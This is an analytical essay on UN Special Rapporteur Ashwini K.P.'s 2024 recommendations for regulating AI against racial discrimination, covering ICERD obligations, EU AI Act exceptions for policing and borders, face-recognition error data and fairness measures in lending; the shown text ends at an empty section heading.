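# Ashwini K.P.'s recommendations to states for regulating AI against racial discrimination

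## The 2024 report and the law it builds on

Ashwini K.P. is an Indian political scientist who serves as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on racism. Her report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024), deals with artificial intelligence (AI), software that classifies, predicts or generates things from patterns in data. She argues that AI already contributes to racial discrimination in policing, health care and education, and that people tolerate this because they assume technology is neutral. She mainly asks governments to regulate AI through binding law grounded in international human rights law. Paragraph 68 lists fifteen measures for states, from checks before a system is used to remedies for the people it harms.

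### The office and the making of the report

A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject. The post on racism dates from 1993, according to *Former UN Special Rapporteur on Racism*, a page by the Promise Institute, the human rights institute at UCLA's law school. The Wire (2022), an Indian news site, reported that E. Tendayi Achiume of Zambia had resigned before the end of her term and that the Council appointed Ashwini K.P. on 7 October 2022. According to Ashwini's speaker biography on the event site Sched, she had researched caste and other discrimination by descent before she took office on 1 November as the sixth holder of the post. Deccan Herald (2022) noted that she was the first Asian in the post and came from a family of Dalits, the communities that the caste system ranks lowest.

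She visits countries to investigate, reports to the Council and the General Assembly, and comments in public on what governments do. UN News' *US ‘at a critical juncture’ in fight against racism* (2023) covers her two-week visit to the United States in the autumn of 2023, when she urged more effort against "enduring systemic racism". She cannot order a government to change a law, fine a company or award anyone damages, and her recommendations do not bind states. Any force paragraph 68 has must therefore come from her evidence and from treaties that states have already joined. She still held the office in late 2026. Global Issues' *Racism significantly impacts access to sport* (2026) covers a report she presented that July, and on 23 October the Hindustan Times' *UN Special Rapporteur on racism accuses Canada of scapegoating foreign students* (2026) carried a statement she had made as Special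 Rapporteur.

The Council asks for an annual report, and she chose AI as the topic. She invited submissions from governments, civil society groups, international organisations and national human rights institutions. Two law school clinics, one at Harvard and one at Stanford, helped with research and analysis, as did the Stanford Center for Racial Justice. The report draws on submissions, journalism and published studies rather than tests of her own, and the evidence is stronger for some claims than others. She cites a well-known experimental study on bias in commercial face-analysis software, but her statement that governments and others use AI to profile people by ethnic identity rests on a single submission, from the group NetMission.Asia. She often writes "reportedly", which is appropriate given the uneven evidence.

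### How an AI system comes to discriminate

Ashwini K.P. asks lawmakers to consider AI in terms of systemic racism, meaning the laws, policies, practices and attitudes that together produce racial discrimination, whether or not anyone intends it. She groups the causes under four headings: data problems, algorithm design, deliberate discriminatory use and lack of accountability. An example in paragraph 40 helps show how they fit together. Some health-care providers use an algorithm, a set of computational rules, to identify patients who should get extra care. Medical need is hard to measure from a database, so the designers used past health-care costs as a proxy. But those costs depend on how easily people can get treatment as well as on how ill they are.

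Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's recorded cost equals need multiplied by access, and that the algorithm offers extra care to anyone whose cost reaches 6. A patient from a group with full access (1.0) qualifies at a need of 6, but a patient from a group with poorer access (0.6) qualifies only at a need of 10 (0.6 × 10 = 6). The second patient's need must be two thirds greater to get the same help, even though the algorithm doesn't use race as an input and no one intended to harm the second group. Ashwini K.P. cites no study for this case, but the mechanism requires only that spending follows access and that access differs by race.

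The data problems she describes include records that under-represent or over-represent some groups, as when Black Americans are over-represented in police photograph databases. Complete records can also perpetuate past inequality. The cost data may be accurate, but they make years of unequal access to care look like good health. If the patients the algorithm passes over then receive less treatment, next year's data will again show them costing less. She also counts privacy violations as data problems, such as when health app data reach the police without consent. This is a somewhat different complaint, since it concerns who sees the data rather than what a system infers from them.

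Algorithm design covers the choices people make about what to measure, where to set thresholds and what counts as success. Her example is a lender that uses credit scores to define risk, which disadvantages groups whose scores are lower for reasons connected to past exclusion. The health-care algorithm has the same flaw, and more data would not fix it. Records on every patient in the country would make its cost predictions more accurate, but cost is the wrong thing to predict. A regulator who checked only whether the data represented the population would miss this flaw.

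People can also deliberately use a working AI system against a racial group, by placing surveillance in its neighbourhoods or generating racist disinformation. *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, by her predecessor Achiume (2020), describes a stark case in which Chinese authorities used facial recognition and cameras to pick out Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by their appearance and log their movements. Greater accuracy would make such a system more harmful to the people it tracks.

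The last heading, lack of accountability, explains why the other faults persist. Engineers may be unable to say which factors produced a given output (the "black box" problem), and contracts and intellectual property law keep outsiders from examining the system. A court can ask an official why they refused someone a service, but an automated decision often leaves no record of the reasons. Ashwini K.P. overstates when she writes that AI algorithms constantly update themselves, since many systems in use stay fixed until the developer issues a new version. Her conclusion still holds, because even if the cost-based algorithm were a short formula that any clerk could follow, a patient it passed over would not know it existed.

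### From the treaty to a duty to regulate

The legal argument starts from the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965), or ICERD, which came into force on 4 January 1969 and binds the states that have joined it.

The first concerns the definition of discrimination. Article 1(1) covers distinctions between people, including exclusions and preferences, that are based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin and have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because of the words "or effect", Ashwini K.P. holds that intent is irrelevant when an AI system causes discrimination. That is broadly right, but the distinction must also be "based on" race or one of the other grounds, and a hospital could reply that its algorithm sorts people by cost. Achiume's answer was that the committee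 of experts that oversees ICERD reads equality as substantive, so indirect and unintended discrimination counts too. The committee's readings carry authority but are not treaty text, and a government that wanted to resist would probably do so on this point.

Article 2 obliges states not to engage in racial discrimination, to ensure that public authorities at every level don't either, and to amend or repeal laws that have the effect of creating or perpetuating it. Article 5 requires equality before the law in the enjoyment of many rights, including security of person, education, social services and medical care, so it covers the patient in the example. Article 6 adds a right to effective remedies.

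The third step extends the duty to AI. This is simple when a public hospital or police force uses the system, because a state keeps its obligations when it hands a decision to software. It is harder when a company uses it, because human rights treaties bind states rather than companies. Here Ashwini K.P. relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states must protect people from abuses by third parties, including businesses. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and Article 2(1)(d) of the UN convention would have been a firmer basis. It obliges each party to prohibit and end racial discrimination by any person, group or organisation, using all appropriate means, "including legislation as required by circumstances".

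From these steps she concludes that states must regulate AI. The words just quoted support that conclusion, but they make legislation a duty only where circumstances require it, so her case depends on whether existing law is enough. A government could point out that it already forbids racial discrimination in health care and that the patient is free to sue. Ashwini K.P.'s best reply, drawn from her account of accountability, is that a right to sue is of little use to a patient who cannot discover the algorithm or obtain evidence of how it ranked her. The case for new duties on AI therefore rests on a factual claim about how hard these systems are to challenge, as well as on the treaty. It does not settle what those duties should be. ICERD would not prevent a state from shifting the burden of proof onto the hospital instead of passing an AI statute.

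Parties to ICERD are bound to refrain from racial discrimination, review their laws and policies, prohibit discrimination by private bodies, guarantee equality in the rights named in article 5 and provide remedies. The treaty's text does not oblige them to require assessments before an AI system goes into use, order regular audits or teach the public about AI. Ashwini K.P. proposes these measures as ways to meet the treaty obligations. She mostly marks the difference by writing that states "must" act when she explains the treaty and "should" act throughout paragraph 68. But some of the "should" items restate existing duties in softer language. For example, parties to ICERD are already obliged to give victims of discrimination access to remedies and to avoid exceptions that could lead to breaches of the prohibition.

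### The rejection of "colour-blind" rules

Achiume had made much of this argument four years earlier. She applied the same treaty to digital technologies in general and asked for mandatory impact assessments of systems that public authorities adopt, a request that Ashwini K.P. extends to all AI. Achiume's central demand was that states reject a "colour-blind" approach to regulation, by which she meant one that avoids any explicit analysis of race and treats everyone alike, even where history has left people in different positions.

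The cost-based algorithm illustrates her concern. It contains no racial variable, so an inspector who ignored race would find nothing wrong with it. To find the fault, the inspector has to compare how sick Black and white patients with the same score are, which requires disaggregated data, meaning statistics broken down by race or ethnicity. Achiume observed that some EU countries prohibit the collection of such data, and argued that this prevents them from meeting their obligations. When Ashwini K.P. presented her own report on 8 July 2024, Brazil, speaking for a group of Latin American states, stressed the need for disaggregated data, as the Geneva organisation ISHR recorded in *HRC56* (2024).

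Both rapporteurs reject colour-blind regulation and want regulators to examine a system's results by race, whether or not the system uses race as an input. Using race as an input can itself cause harm. Ashwini K.P. describes an American calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It applied correction factors that lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women, which may have discouraged doctors from offering them the option.

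Paragraph 66 of the 2024 report contains a drafting slip. It opens by recalling Achiume's call to reject the colour-blind approach, but a few lines later it refers to "the clarity and timeliness of prior calls for a “colour-blind” approach", which taken alone means the reverse. The opening sentence and the rest of the argument make clear that "for" should be "against".

### The EU AI Act in outline

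The European Union's AI Act is the obvious law to compare with her requests because it is binding and applies across sectors. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, calls it "product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025). Lawmakers wanted to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep member states from fragmenting the European market with their own rules. The Act differs in kind from ICERD, under which the question is what happened to people's rights. Applying the Act mostly means determining which category a system belongs to and whether the responsible companies and authorities have met the requirements for that category.

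The top category consists of banned practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. The next category is high-risk systems, which the Act permits only under set duties. These include AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices and toys (Annex I), and stand-alone uses that chiefly threaten fundamental rights, such as hiring or predicting criminal offences (Annex III). A lighter category requires transparency, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are dealing with a machine. General-purpose models, the kind behind such chatbots, have separate rules, and most other systems face no new requirements.

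Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market. As Smuha sets out, providers must manage risks, govern the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The deployer, the party that uses the system, has fewer duties, though some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. National authorities supervise, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

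A public health service that used the cost-based algorithm to decide who was eligible for care would probably fall under Annex III, which includes eligibility for essential public services. Although its patients would be harmed just as much, a private clinic that ran the same software might not fall under it unless the software counted as a medical device that needs outside certification.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the European Union has since postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement is in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026.

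| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual imagery of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products (previously 2 August 2027) |
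| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row reflects a generous rule for systems already on the market. Under the amended article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Union explains in the recitals that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it may go on selling the same model unchanged. A company that brought a high-risk system to private buyers in November 2027 could in principle sell it for years without meeting the high-risk duties.

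Ashwini K.P. assessed the Act in the spring of 2024, before it entered into force and two years before the postponement. She welcomed its references to race, its bans, its safeguards for high-risk uses and its remedies, but objected to its exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

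## Binding rules, and exceptions for police and borders

Recommendation 68(i) deals with exceptions for police and borders. It is one of four recommendations in which Ashwini K.P. describes the kind of law she wants. In the other three, she asks states to act more urgently, connect AI legislation to their existing laws, and use voluntary standards only to supplement binding rules.

### Joining AI law to other law

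Recommendation 68(a) is the vaguest of the four. Ashwini K.P. asks for "a greater sense of urgency" because the technology develops quickly and already causes discrimination in many areas of life, but she sets no deadline, so it is hard to say when a state has failed to comply. A state may also pass a law early but delay applying it, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Meanwhile, the state still has its older laws, and 68(b) concerns how to use them.

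She asks there for frameworks that are based on an understanding of systemic racism and on human rights law, and that avoid "siloed approaches". She lists dedicated AI legislation, privacy law, freedom of information law, anti-discrimination law and sector-specific rules. The cost-based health algorithm shows why a state might need all of them. An AI statute can require the developer to test the software before selling it, but a patient whom the software passed over would need anti-discrimination law to get compensation, and she would have to know what happened. Privacy law may let the patient see the score the hospital holds on her, and if the hospital is public, a freedom of information request may reveal the contract for the software. A health regulator can address the fault directly by telling hospitals to stop using cost as a measure of need.

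These laws can also obstruct each other. Privacy law often restricts the racial data that a regulator needs. Freedom of information laws tend to exempt police investigations and rarely apply to private companies. Ashwini K.P. asks states to take all these laws into account but does not say which should take priority when they conflict, so anyone drafting a bill would have to decide.

In recommendation 68(c), Ashwini K.P. objects only to relying on voluntary standards alone. She accepts that they can give practical guidance on how to carry out a legal duty. The EU AI Act already combines voluntary standards with a legal duty. It requires providers of high-risk systems to govern their data properly, and a company that follows the official European technical standard is legally presumed to have done so. A company can prove compliance another way, but it must still comply. A purely voluntary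 code imposes no such duty, and developers with the most biased products have the least reason to sign it.

A year after Ashwini K.P.'s report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) examined how states regulate the AI that governments and companies buy. ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* reports that the group noted states were increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation. Some of the national projects Ashwini K.P. had described moved away from binding legislation, as the end of this section explains.

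### The exceptions in the EU Act

In 68(i) she asks states to keep out of their AI rules any exception that "could lead to violations" of the international ban on racial discrimination. This leaves room for some exceptions. For example, letting a laboratory try out a system on invented records before assessing it could hardly discriminate against anyone. But "could lead" is a low threshold, and a strict reader might use it to oppose almost any latitude for the police. A workable test would be whether an exception removes a safeguard that might otherwise have prevented or exposed discrimination.

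She welcomes some features of the EU Act and recognises that a binding act will have a large effect by harmonising national law across the Union. But she objects that police, immigration and border authorities get exceptions, although policing and immigration control have a long history of racial discrimination. She fears that "parallel legal frameworks" will develop and entrench existing racial hierarchies. She relied on two sources rather than analysing the Act's articles herself. One was a submission from the British campaign group Privacy International, which it describes in *PI seeks to inform report on AI and racial discrimination*. The other was a statement by the digital rights group Access Now, whose title describes the Act as a victory for industry and law enforcement. The Act does contain such exceptions, and the AI Omnibus did not remove them.

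The widest exception in the EU AI Act is for national security. Under article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. Lawmakers included this exception because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Critics object that a government could avoid every safeguard in the Act by labelling its surveillance of a minority as national security. The Act does apply if police also use the system against ordinary crime, but the government applies the label first, and outsiders may never learn enough to dispute it. Ashwini K.P. cites reports that Israeli forces use cameras in Hebron and a database called Wolf Pack to identify Palestinians, most of whom never consented to enrolment. The Act would not apply to such a system if a European army used it only for military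 purposes.

Real-time face recognition is the most disputed case. The Act bans police from using it in public places except to find missing people or particular victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass its own law allowing these uses. Police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Lawmakers judged that the public interest outweighs the risk in these cases, but conceded in the recitals that inaccurate systems can produce biased results by ethnicity. Opponents wanted a complete ban. I think their best argument is that even when a judge decides the search for a suspect is justified, the cameras must scan every passer-by to find one face, and the judge's approval doesn't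 make the software better at telling two Black strangers apart.

Providers of most high-risk AI systems must register them in a public EU database. But systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section, with fewer details, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access. The secrecy protects investigations, since a suspect who knew exactly what a system could detect might evade it. It also keeps lawyers and researchers from learning that the system exists. Lawmakers could have avoided this by publishing each system's name and general purpose while withholding the operational details.

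The exception for human verification is harder to defend. Normally nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14(5) lifts this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The practical concern is that a second check could cause delays, for instance at a busy crossing with few staff. Police still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but the exception lets authorities that can detain people drop the second check. Ashwini K.P. describes a case that shows the harm a wrong match can do. In 2019, police in New Jersey wrongly arrested a Black man after a face recognition error. He spent ten days in jail and faced up to 25 years in prison, and the authorities took almost a year to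 drop the case despite evidence that cleared him. A second reviewer might not have prevented this.

Lastly, systems already in use get extra time to meet the Act's high-risk duties, though its bans apply in the meantime. Lawmakers wanted to give operators time to adapt and to keep the systems running. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. Existing AI components of the EU's large databases on borders, asylum and crime have until the end of that year. These databases include the Visa Information System and Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. The people in them are mostly foreigners who cannot vote in the countries that run them.

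### What the policing figures measure

The harm these exceptions do depends partly on how often the systems make mistakes and whom those mistakes affect. Ashwini K.P. reports that the Delhi police system was accurate in only 2 per cent of cases and put minorities at a disproportionate risk of false arrest. She also reports that 90 per cent of the people arrested through face recognition in Brazilian cities were of African descent.

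The Delhi figure comes from the police, who told the Delhi High Court in 2018 that software they were trying out to trace missing children was about 2 per cent accurate. A search can fail because the child isn't in the database or has grown since the photograph, so the figure doesn't mean that the software named the wrong person 98 times in 100. The figure has no breakdown by religion, caste or ethnicity, so it cannot support the claim about minorities, and it describes software from 2018. It is better evidence of official carelessness, because Delhi police went on using face recognition. After the riots of February 2020, India's home minister told parliament that it had identified more than 1,100 people.

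In Brazil, the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that monitors policing, counted 151 arrests through face recognition in 2019. It could establish race in only 42 of them, and 38 of those people (90.5 per cent) were Black. Ashwini K.P. applies the percentage to everyone arrested, which goes further than the data. More than half the arrests were in the state of Bahia, where roughly four in five residents identify as Black or brown, so the gap between the people arrested and the local population is smaller than the percentage suggests. The study shows, for a small sample, which people police were arresting with the technology, but it does not measure how often the technology misidentified people, since correct matches to people with outstanding warrants also count as arrests. If the warrants already reflect biased policing, even a perfectly accurate system will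 reproduce the bias.

A British test provides the direct measurement missing from both figures. In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test results for the software police use to search the Police National Database for a face, such as one from a shop's security camera. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone not in the database produced a false candidate. At a low match threshold, the rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Black women had the highest rate, at 9.9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men.

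These are rates of false leads rather than false arrests, because an officer still has to look at the candidates, and they apply to one product at one setting. A stricter threshold reduces the gap. The Guardian reported that police leaders ordered a stricter threshold, then reversed the decision after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent and forces complained of losing leads. This supports 68(i) better than either of the older figures, because police gave up a less discriminatory option for operational reasons, which is a good argument for not leaving such choices to their discretion.

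### Nationality and the limits of ICERD

She does not discuss a difficulty in applying her legal argument to borders. Under Article 1(2), ICERD does not apply to distinctions that a state makes "between citizens and non-citizens". Border control consists largely of such distinctions, though it also treats some foreigners differently from others, for example by requiring visas from citizens of one country but not another.

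The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered the second kind in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*. In June 2017 the Emirates broke off relations with Qatar, told Qatari residents to leave within two weeks and barred Qataris from entering. Qatar argued that this was discrimination based on "national origin". In February 2021 the Court held, by eleven votes to six, that it had no jurisdiction because "national origin" in the treaty does not cover current nationality. It reasoned that national origin, like descent, is something a person has from birth, while nationality is a legal status that a state grants and that can change. The exclusion in article 1(2) supported this reading. The Court also rejected a fallback argument about indirect discrimination, finding that measures against Qatari citizens were not racial discrimination under the treaty merely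 because they might have side effects on people of Qatari birth or parentage.

The ICERD committee disagrees. Its General Recommendation 30 of 2004 treats distinctions based on citizenship or immigration status as discrimination unless they serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate to it. On that basis, the committee accepted in 2019 that it could hear Qatar's parallel complaint. The Court knew of the committee's position and declined to follow it. The judgment binds only Qatar and the Emirates, but a government defending its border software would cite it, and few national courts would prefer the committee's reading without a strong reason.

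How far her argument applies therefore depends on what the border system does. If an automatic passport gate fails to recognise dark-skinned travellers more often than others, her argument applies in full, because ICERD covers discrimination based on colour and the fault has nothing to do with the travellers' citizenship. A system that scores travellers by nationality is harder to challenge. The EU's 2018 regulation on ETIAS, its travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, allows screening rules to use characteristics such as nationality, age range, education and occupation, but forbids indicators based on race, colour or ethnic origin. After *Qatar*, using nationality in this way is probably outside ICERD, even where almost everyone with a given passport belongs to the same ethnic group.

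In a middle category of cases, officials might choose nationalities to keep out an ethnic group, or a model trained on past refusals might learn to treat some holders of the same passport as suspicious because of where they were born. A claimant could argue that nationality was a cover for race in the first case, or that the system was sorting by origin in the second. Proving either would require access to the system's design and results, which the closed register and late deadlines make harder to get.

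Ashwini K.P. also cites article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids discrimination on a list of grounds that ends with "other status". In *Gueye v. France* (1989), a case about the pensions of Senegalese soldiers who had served in the French army, the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that nationality can fall under those words, though states may still distinguish by nationality for reasonable and objective reasons. Article 26 would let her challenge arbitrary treatment of foreigners that ICERD does not cover, but 68(i), as worded, covers only racial discrimination. A border exception that harms people purely because of their passports may therefore be unjust and still fall outside what she asks states to avoid.

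### How governments have responded

Governments received the report politely on 8 July 2024. In its *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024), the EU delegation thanked her for her work on managing and regulating AI. Australia went further in its foreign ministry's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024), saying it was "deeply concerned" by her findings and supported "Safety by Design", which means building protections into a system from the start. This approach is compatible with binding law, but a government can endorse it without passing any.

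The American initiative has fared worst of the national ones she described in 2024. She welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI for its attention to bias but regretted that it did not explicitly mention racial discrimination. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. That April he told federal agencies to stop relying, as far as the law allows, on disparate impact, the American doctrine that lets people prove discrimination by its effects. A July 2025 order on the AI models that agencies buy lists "systemic racism" among the ideas to be kept out of them. The United States has been a party to ICERD, which defines racial discrimination by "purpose or effect", since 1994, but its federal policy now directly contradicts 68(b).

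Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put binding controls on high-risk systems, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Federal policy still requires departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate administrative decisions, but this doesn't cover private companies. Brazil made more progress when its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text restricts real-time face recognition in public but allows it for carrying out arrest warrants. The 2019 study counted arrests of this kind.

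The subject has stayed on the Human Rights Council's agenda. In the Council's 2026 debate on racism, regional groups named algorithmic bias as one of the newer forms of racism, according to the Geneva International Centre for Justice. On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, describes it as the Council's first resolution specifically on AI and human rights, and says Bangladesh and other states of the Global South led it. The core group that presented it also included Austria and Greece, according to a press release from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva published by the news site bdnews24 (2026).

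The legal scholar Yuval Shany summarises the Council's resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. The resolution includes several of Ashwini K.P.'s themes. Its preamble lists discrimination, including profiling, among the risks of AI, names victims of racism among the people AI may harm, and calls for human rights due diligence and effective remedies. The operative part calls on states to consider human rights when they develop their own regulatory frameworks, and to take appropriate measures against negative effects. It also says that governance should take account of different national contexts and capacities. These provisions are much looser than the binding law she requested, and Council resolutions do not themselves bind states.

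Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it is deficient in several ways. In a joint assessment in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups wanted stronger language on how AI increases the risks to historically marginalised groups, and regretted that the resolution did not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance.

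## Checks and bans before a system is used

In recommendation 68(d), the most demanding on her list, Ashwini K.P. asks states to create a legal duty to carry out "comprehensive human rights due diligence assessments" in the development and deployment of all AI technologies. The assessments should include explicit criteria for racial and ethnic bias, protocols for testing data, and thresholds. They should be complete before a new system goes into use, particularly in schools, policing and health care.

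Her report gives examples of what can happen without such checks. A growing number of Brazilian schools use face recognition to take attendance and improve security. According to a submission from the research group InternetLab, neither municipalities nor states had studied the effects on human rights or the risk of discrimination before they started using it. In a Dutch case, students of African descent had to shine lights in their faces before the software that controlled access to an exam would recognise them. A trial with a few dozen volunteers of different skin tones would probably have exposed that fault beforehand.

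### What the duty involves

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process. As Achiume explained in 2020, a company assesses its actual and potential effects on human rights, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports on them. It makes sense to require the assessment before launch, but the company cannot complete due diligence then, because the system will be used on new people and new data for years. Ashwini K.P. covers the later checks in a separate recommendation on monitoring.

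Achiume wanted "racial equality and non-discrimination human rights impact assessments" before public authorities adopted a system, which made race the main subject of the assessment. The 2024 version in 68(d) does not use the phrase "racial equality" impact assessment. It includes race as one set of criteria in a general human rights review, so an assessor could cover it only briefly.

Ashwini K.P. also doesn't say in 68(d) whether the developer or the user must do the work. Each has information the other lacks. The developer of a face recognition product can measure its error rates across skin tones, but only a school that uses it knows what happens to a pupil the camera fails to recognise. For users, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights called on businesses to carry out robust due diligence and disclose their use of AI and its risks, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on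 Transnational Corporations* (2025).

The UN human rights office described the duty in more detail in a report published on 18 June 2026. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists the main parts as human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring in real conditions. Assessors should look for discriminatory outcomes, errors and privacy violations, and should involve affected communities as well as technical experts. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* adds that the process must be able to identify harms to whole groups and harms that accumulate. This matters for racial bias because refused applicants see only their own result, and finding a pattern requires comparing thousands of decisions.

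The office treats due diligence as a duty of states as well as companies. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the legal writer García Salamanca explains that the duty arises when a state knows or ought to know of a risk. Researchers have documented algorithmic bias for years, so a government can hardly claim it was unaware. He also points out that many countries require public authorities to assess their systems in general terms, but have no binding standards for buying AI from private companies. A school board, for example, has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, when it can still insist on seeing test results. García Salamanca notes that the office proposes no binding mechanism to make unwilling states comply.

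### The missing measure

Ashwini K.P. asks for thresholds but doesn't specify a number or what to measure. Lending, one of her examples, shows why this matters. A bank's model might approve 80 per cent of the applicants who would repay a loan and 10 per cent of those who would not. If these rates are the same for two groups of 1,000 applicants each, but more people in group A would repay, the model approves more people in group A.

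| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 240 |
| Approved and would not repay | 50 | 70 |
| Total approved | 450 | 310 |

An assessor who compared error rates would pass the model, since it makes mistakes equally often in both groups. An assessor who compared approval rates would find 45 per cent for group A and 31 per cent for group B, a ratio of 0.69. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. An assessor who looked only at approved borrowers would find that 89 per cent of group A repay, compared with 77 per cent of group B. This suggests that the bank held group A to a stricter standard, although more people in group B are left with debts they cannot pay.

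Better software would not remove the conflict. In this model, people who would repay are eight times as likely to get a loan as people who would not, so the odds of repayment are eight times as high among a group's approved borrowers as in the whole group. Group A's odds are 1 to 1 before approval and 8 to 1 after it, so 89 per cent of its approved borrowers repay. Group B's odds are 3 to 7 before approval and 24 to 7 after it, so 77 per cent repay. As long as the groups start from different odds, equal error rates produce unequal repayment among approved borrowers. A model that made no mistakes would approve 500 people in group A and 300 in group B, and its approval ratio would fall to 0.60.

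The choice of measure therefore depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. If past exclusion left them poorer, the approval ratio reflects the effect of that exclusion, while a comparison of error rates takes their ability to repay as given. But equal approvals can hurt the people they are supposed to help, because to approve 450 people in group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 150 who could not repay. The bank also has to estimate its error rates, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

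A state could pass 68(d) into law word for word and still let each bank choose a measure that its model passes. Requiring the same measure for all AI would be no better, because different decisions do different kinds of harm. The rate of false matches matters most for police face recognition, while the cost-based health algorithm is better judged by whether patients of different races with the same score are equally ill. A workable statute would specify who sets the measure for each sector and require companies to publish their results on the other measures too, so that outsiders could see problems that the chosen measure missed.

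### When to ban a system

In 68(e) Ashwini K.P. asks states to "consider prohibiting" AI systems, including racially discriminatory ones, once their risks to human rights "have been shown" to be unacceptable. This is oddly mild, because a party to ICERD must already bring racial discrimination to an end. When a system discriminates, the state has to act, though it might repair the system instead of banning it.

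The words "have been shown" also put the burden of proof on whoever wants the ban. A patient whom the health algorithm passed over would need evidence that the hospital and the developer hold. Achiume, by contrast, wrote that prevention may sometimes require outright bans on public authorities' use of a technology "until the risk of their harm is sufficiently mitigated", and gave San Francisco's ban on face recognition by local government as a good example. Such a ban keeps officials from using the software until someone shows that it is safe enough, while 68(e) lets them keep using it as critics collect evidence.

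If states also adopted 68(d), the difference would shrink, because developers would have to produce evidence before launch. In her recommendation on transparency, Ashwini K.P. mentions cases where AI use is "deemed permissible" based on due diligence, which suggests that someone must approve it. She does not say who, or what should happen when an assessment finds bias above the threshold.

The human rights office came closer to Achiume's position in 2026. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports the office as saying that states should not use certain systems, or should prohibit them, where serious risks cannot be effectively reduced. García Salamanca infers that this shifts the burden of demonstrating safety onto states. He bases this on the precautionary principle, which allows action before harm is fully proven.

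In a speech, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, noted that a new drug can go through 10 to 15 years of trials and review before it reaches the market, and asked whether people take the same care with AI. The comparison supports placing the burden on the developer. It is less helpful for deciding what to test for, because doctors mostly agree on what counts as a cure, while the bank's assessors could not agree on a definition of fairness.

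### Banned practices in the EU

The EU AI Act defines the practices it bans, so a regulator need not prove that a particular product harmed anyone. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes several bans relevant to race. Nobody may use a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, with an exception for law enforcement. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Ashwini K.P. had criticised emotion-recognition software in schools because it attributes contempt and anger to people of African descent more often than to white people.

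The Act also bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or an assessment of personality. The ban does not cover software that ranks neighbourhoods, even where almost everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to the same ethnic group. No item on the Act's list of banned practices bans a system because its results are discriminatory. A loan model that refused every Black applicant would not be a banned practice under the Act, though it would break other EU law, which article 5 leaves intact.

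Legislators can extend the list, as they did in 2026 with the bans on sexual imagery. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, accepts that the harm was severe but objects to the rushed procedure. It criticises lawmakers for leaving other gaps, including emotion recognition in policing and migration. EU companies may also still export systems that they cannot lawfully sell at home.

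### Checks on high-risk systems

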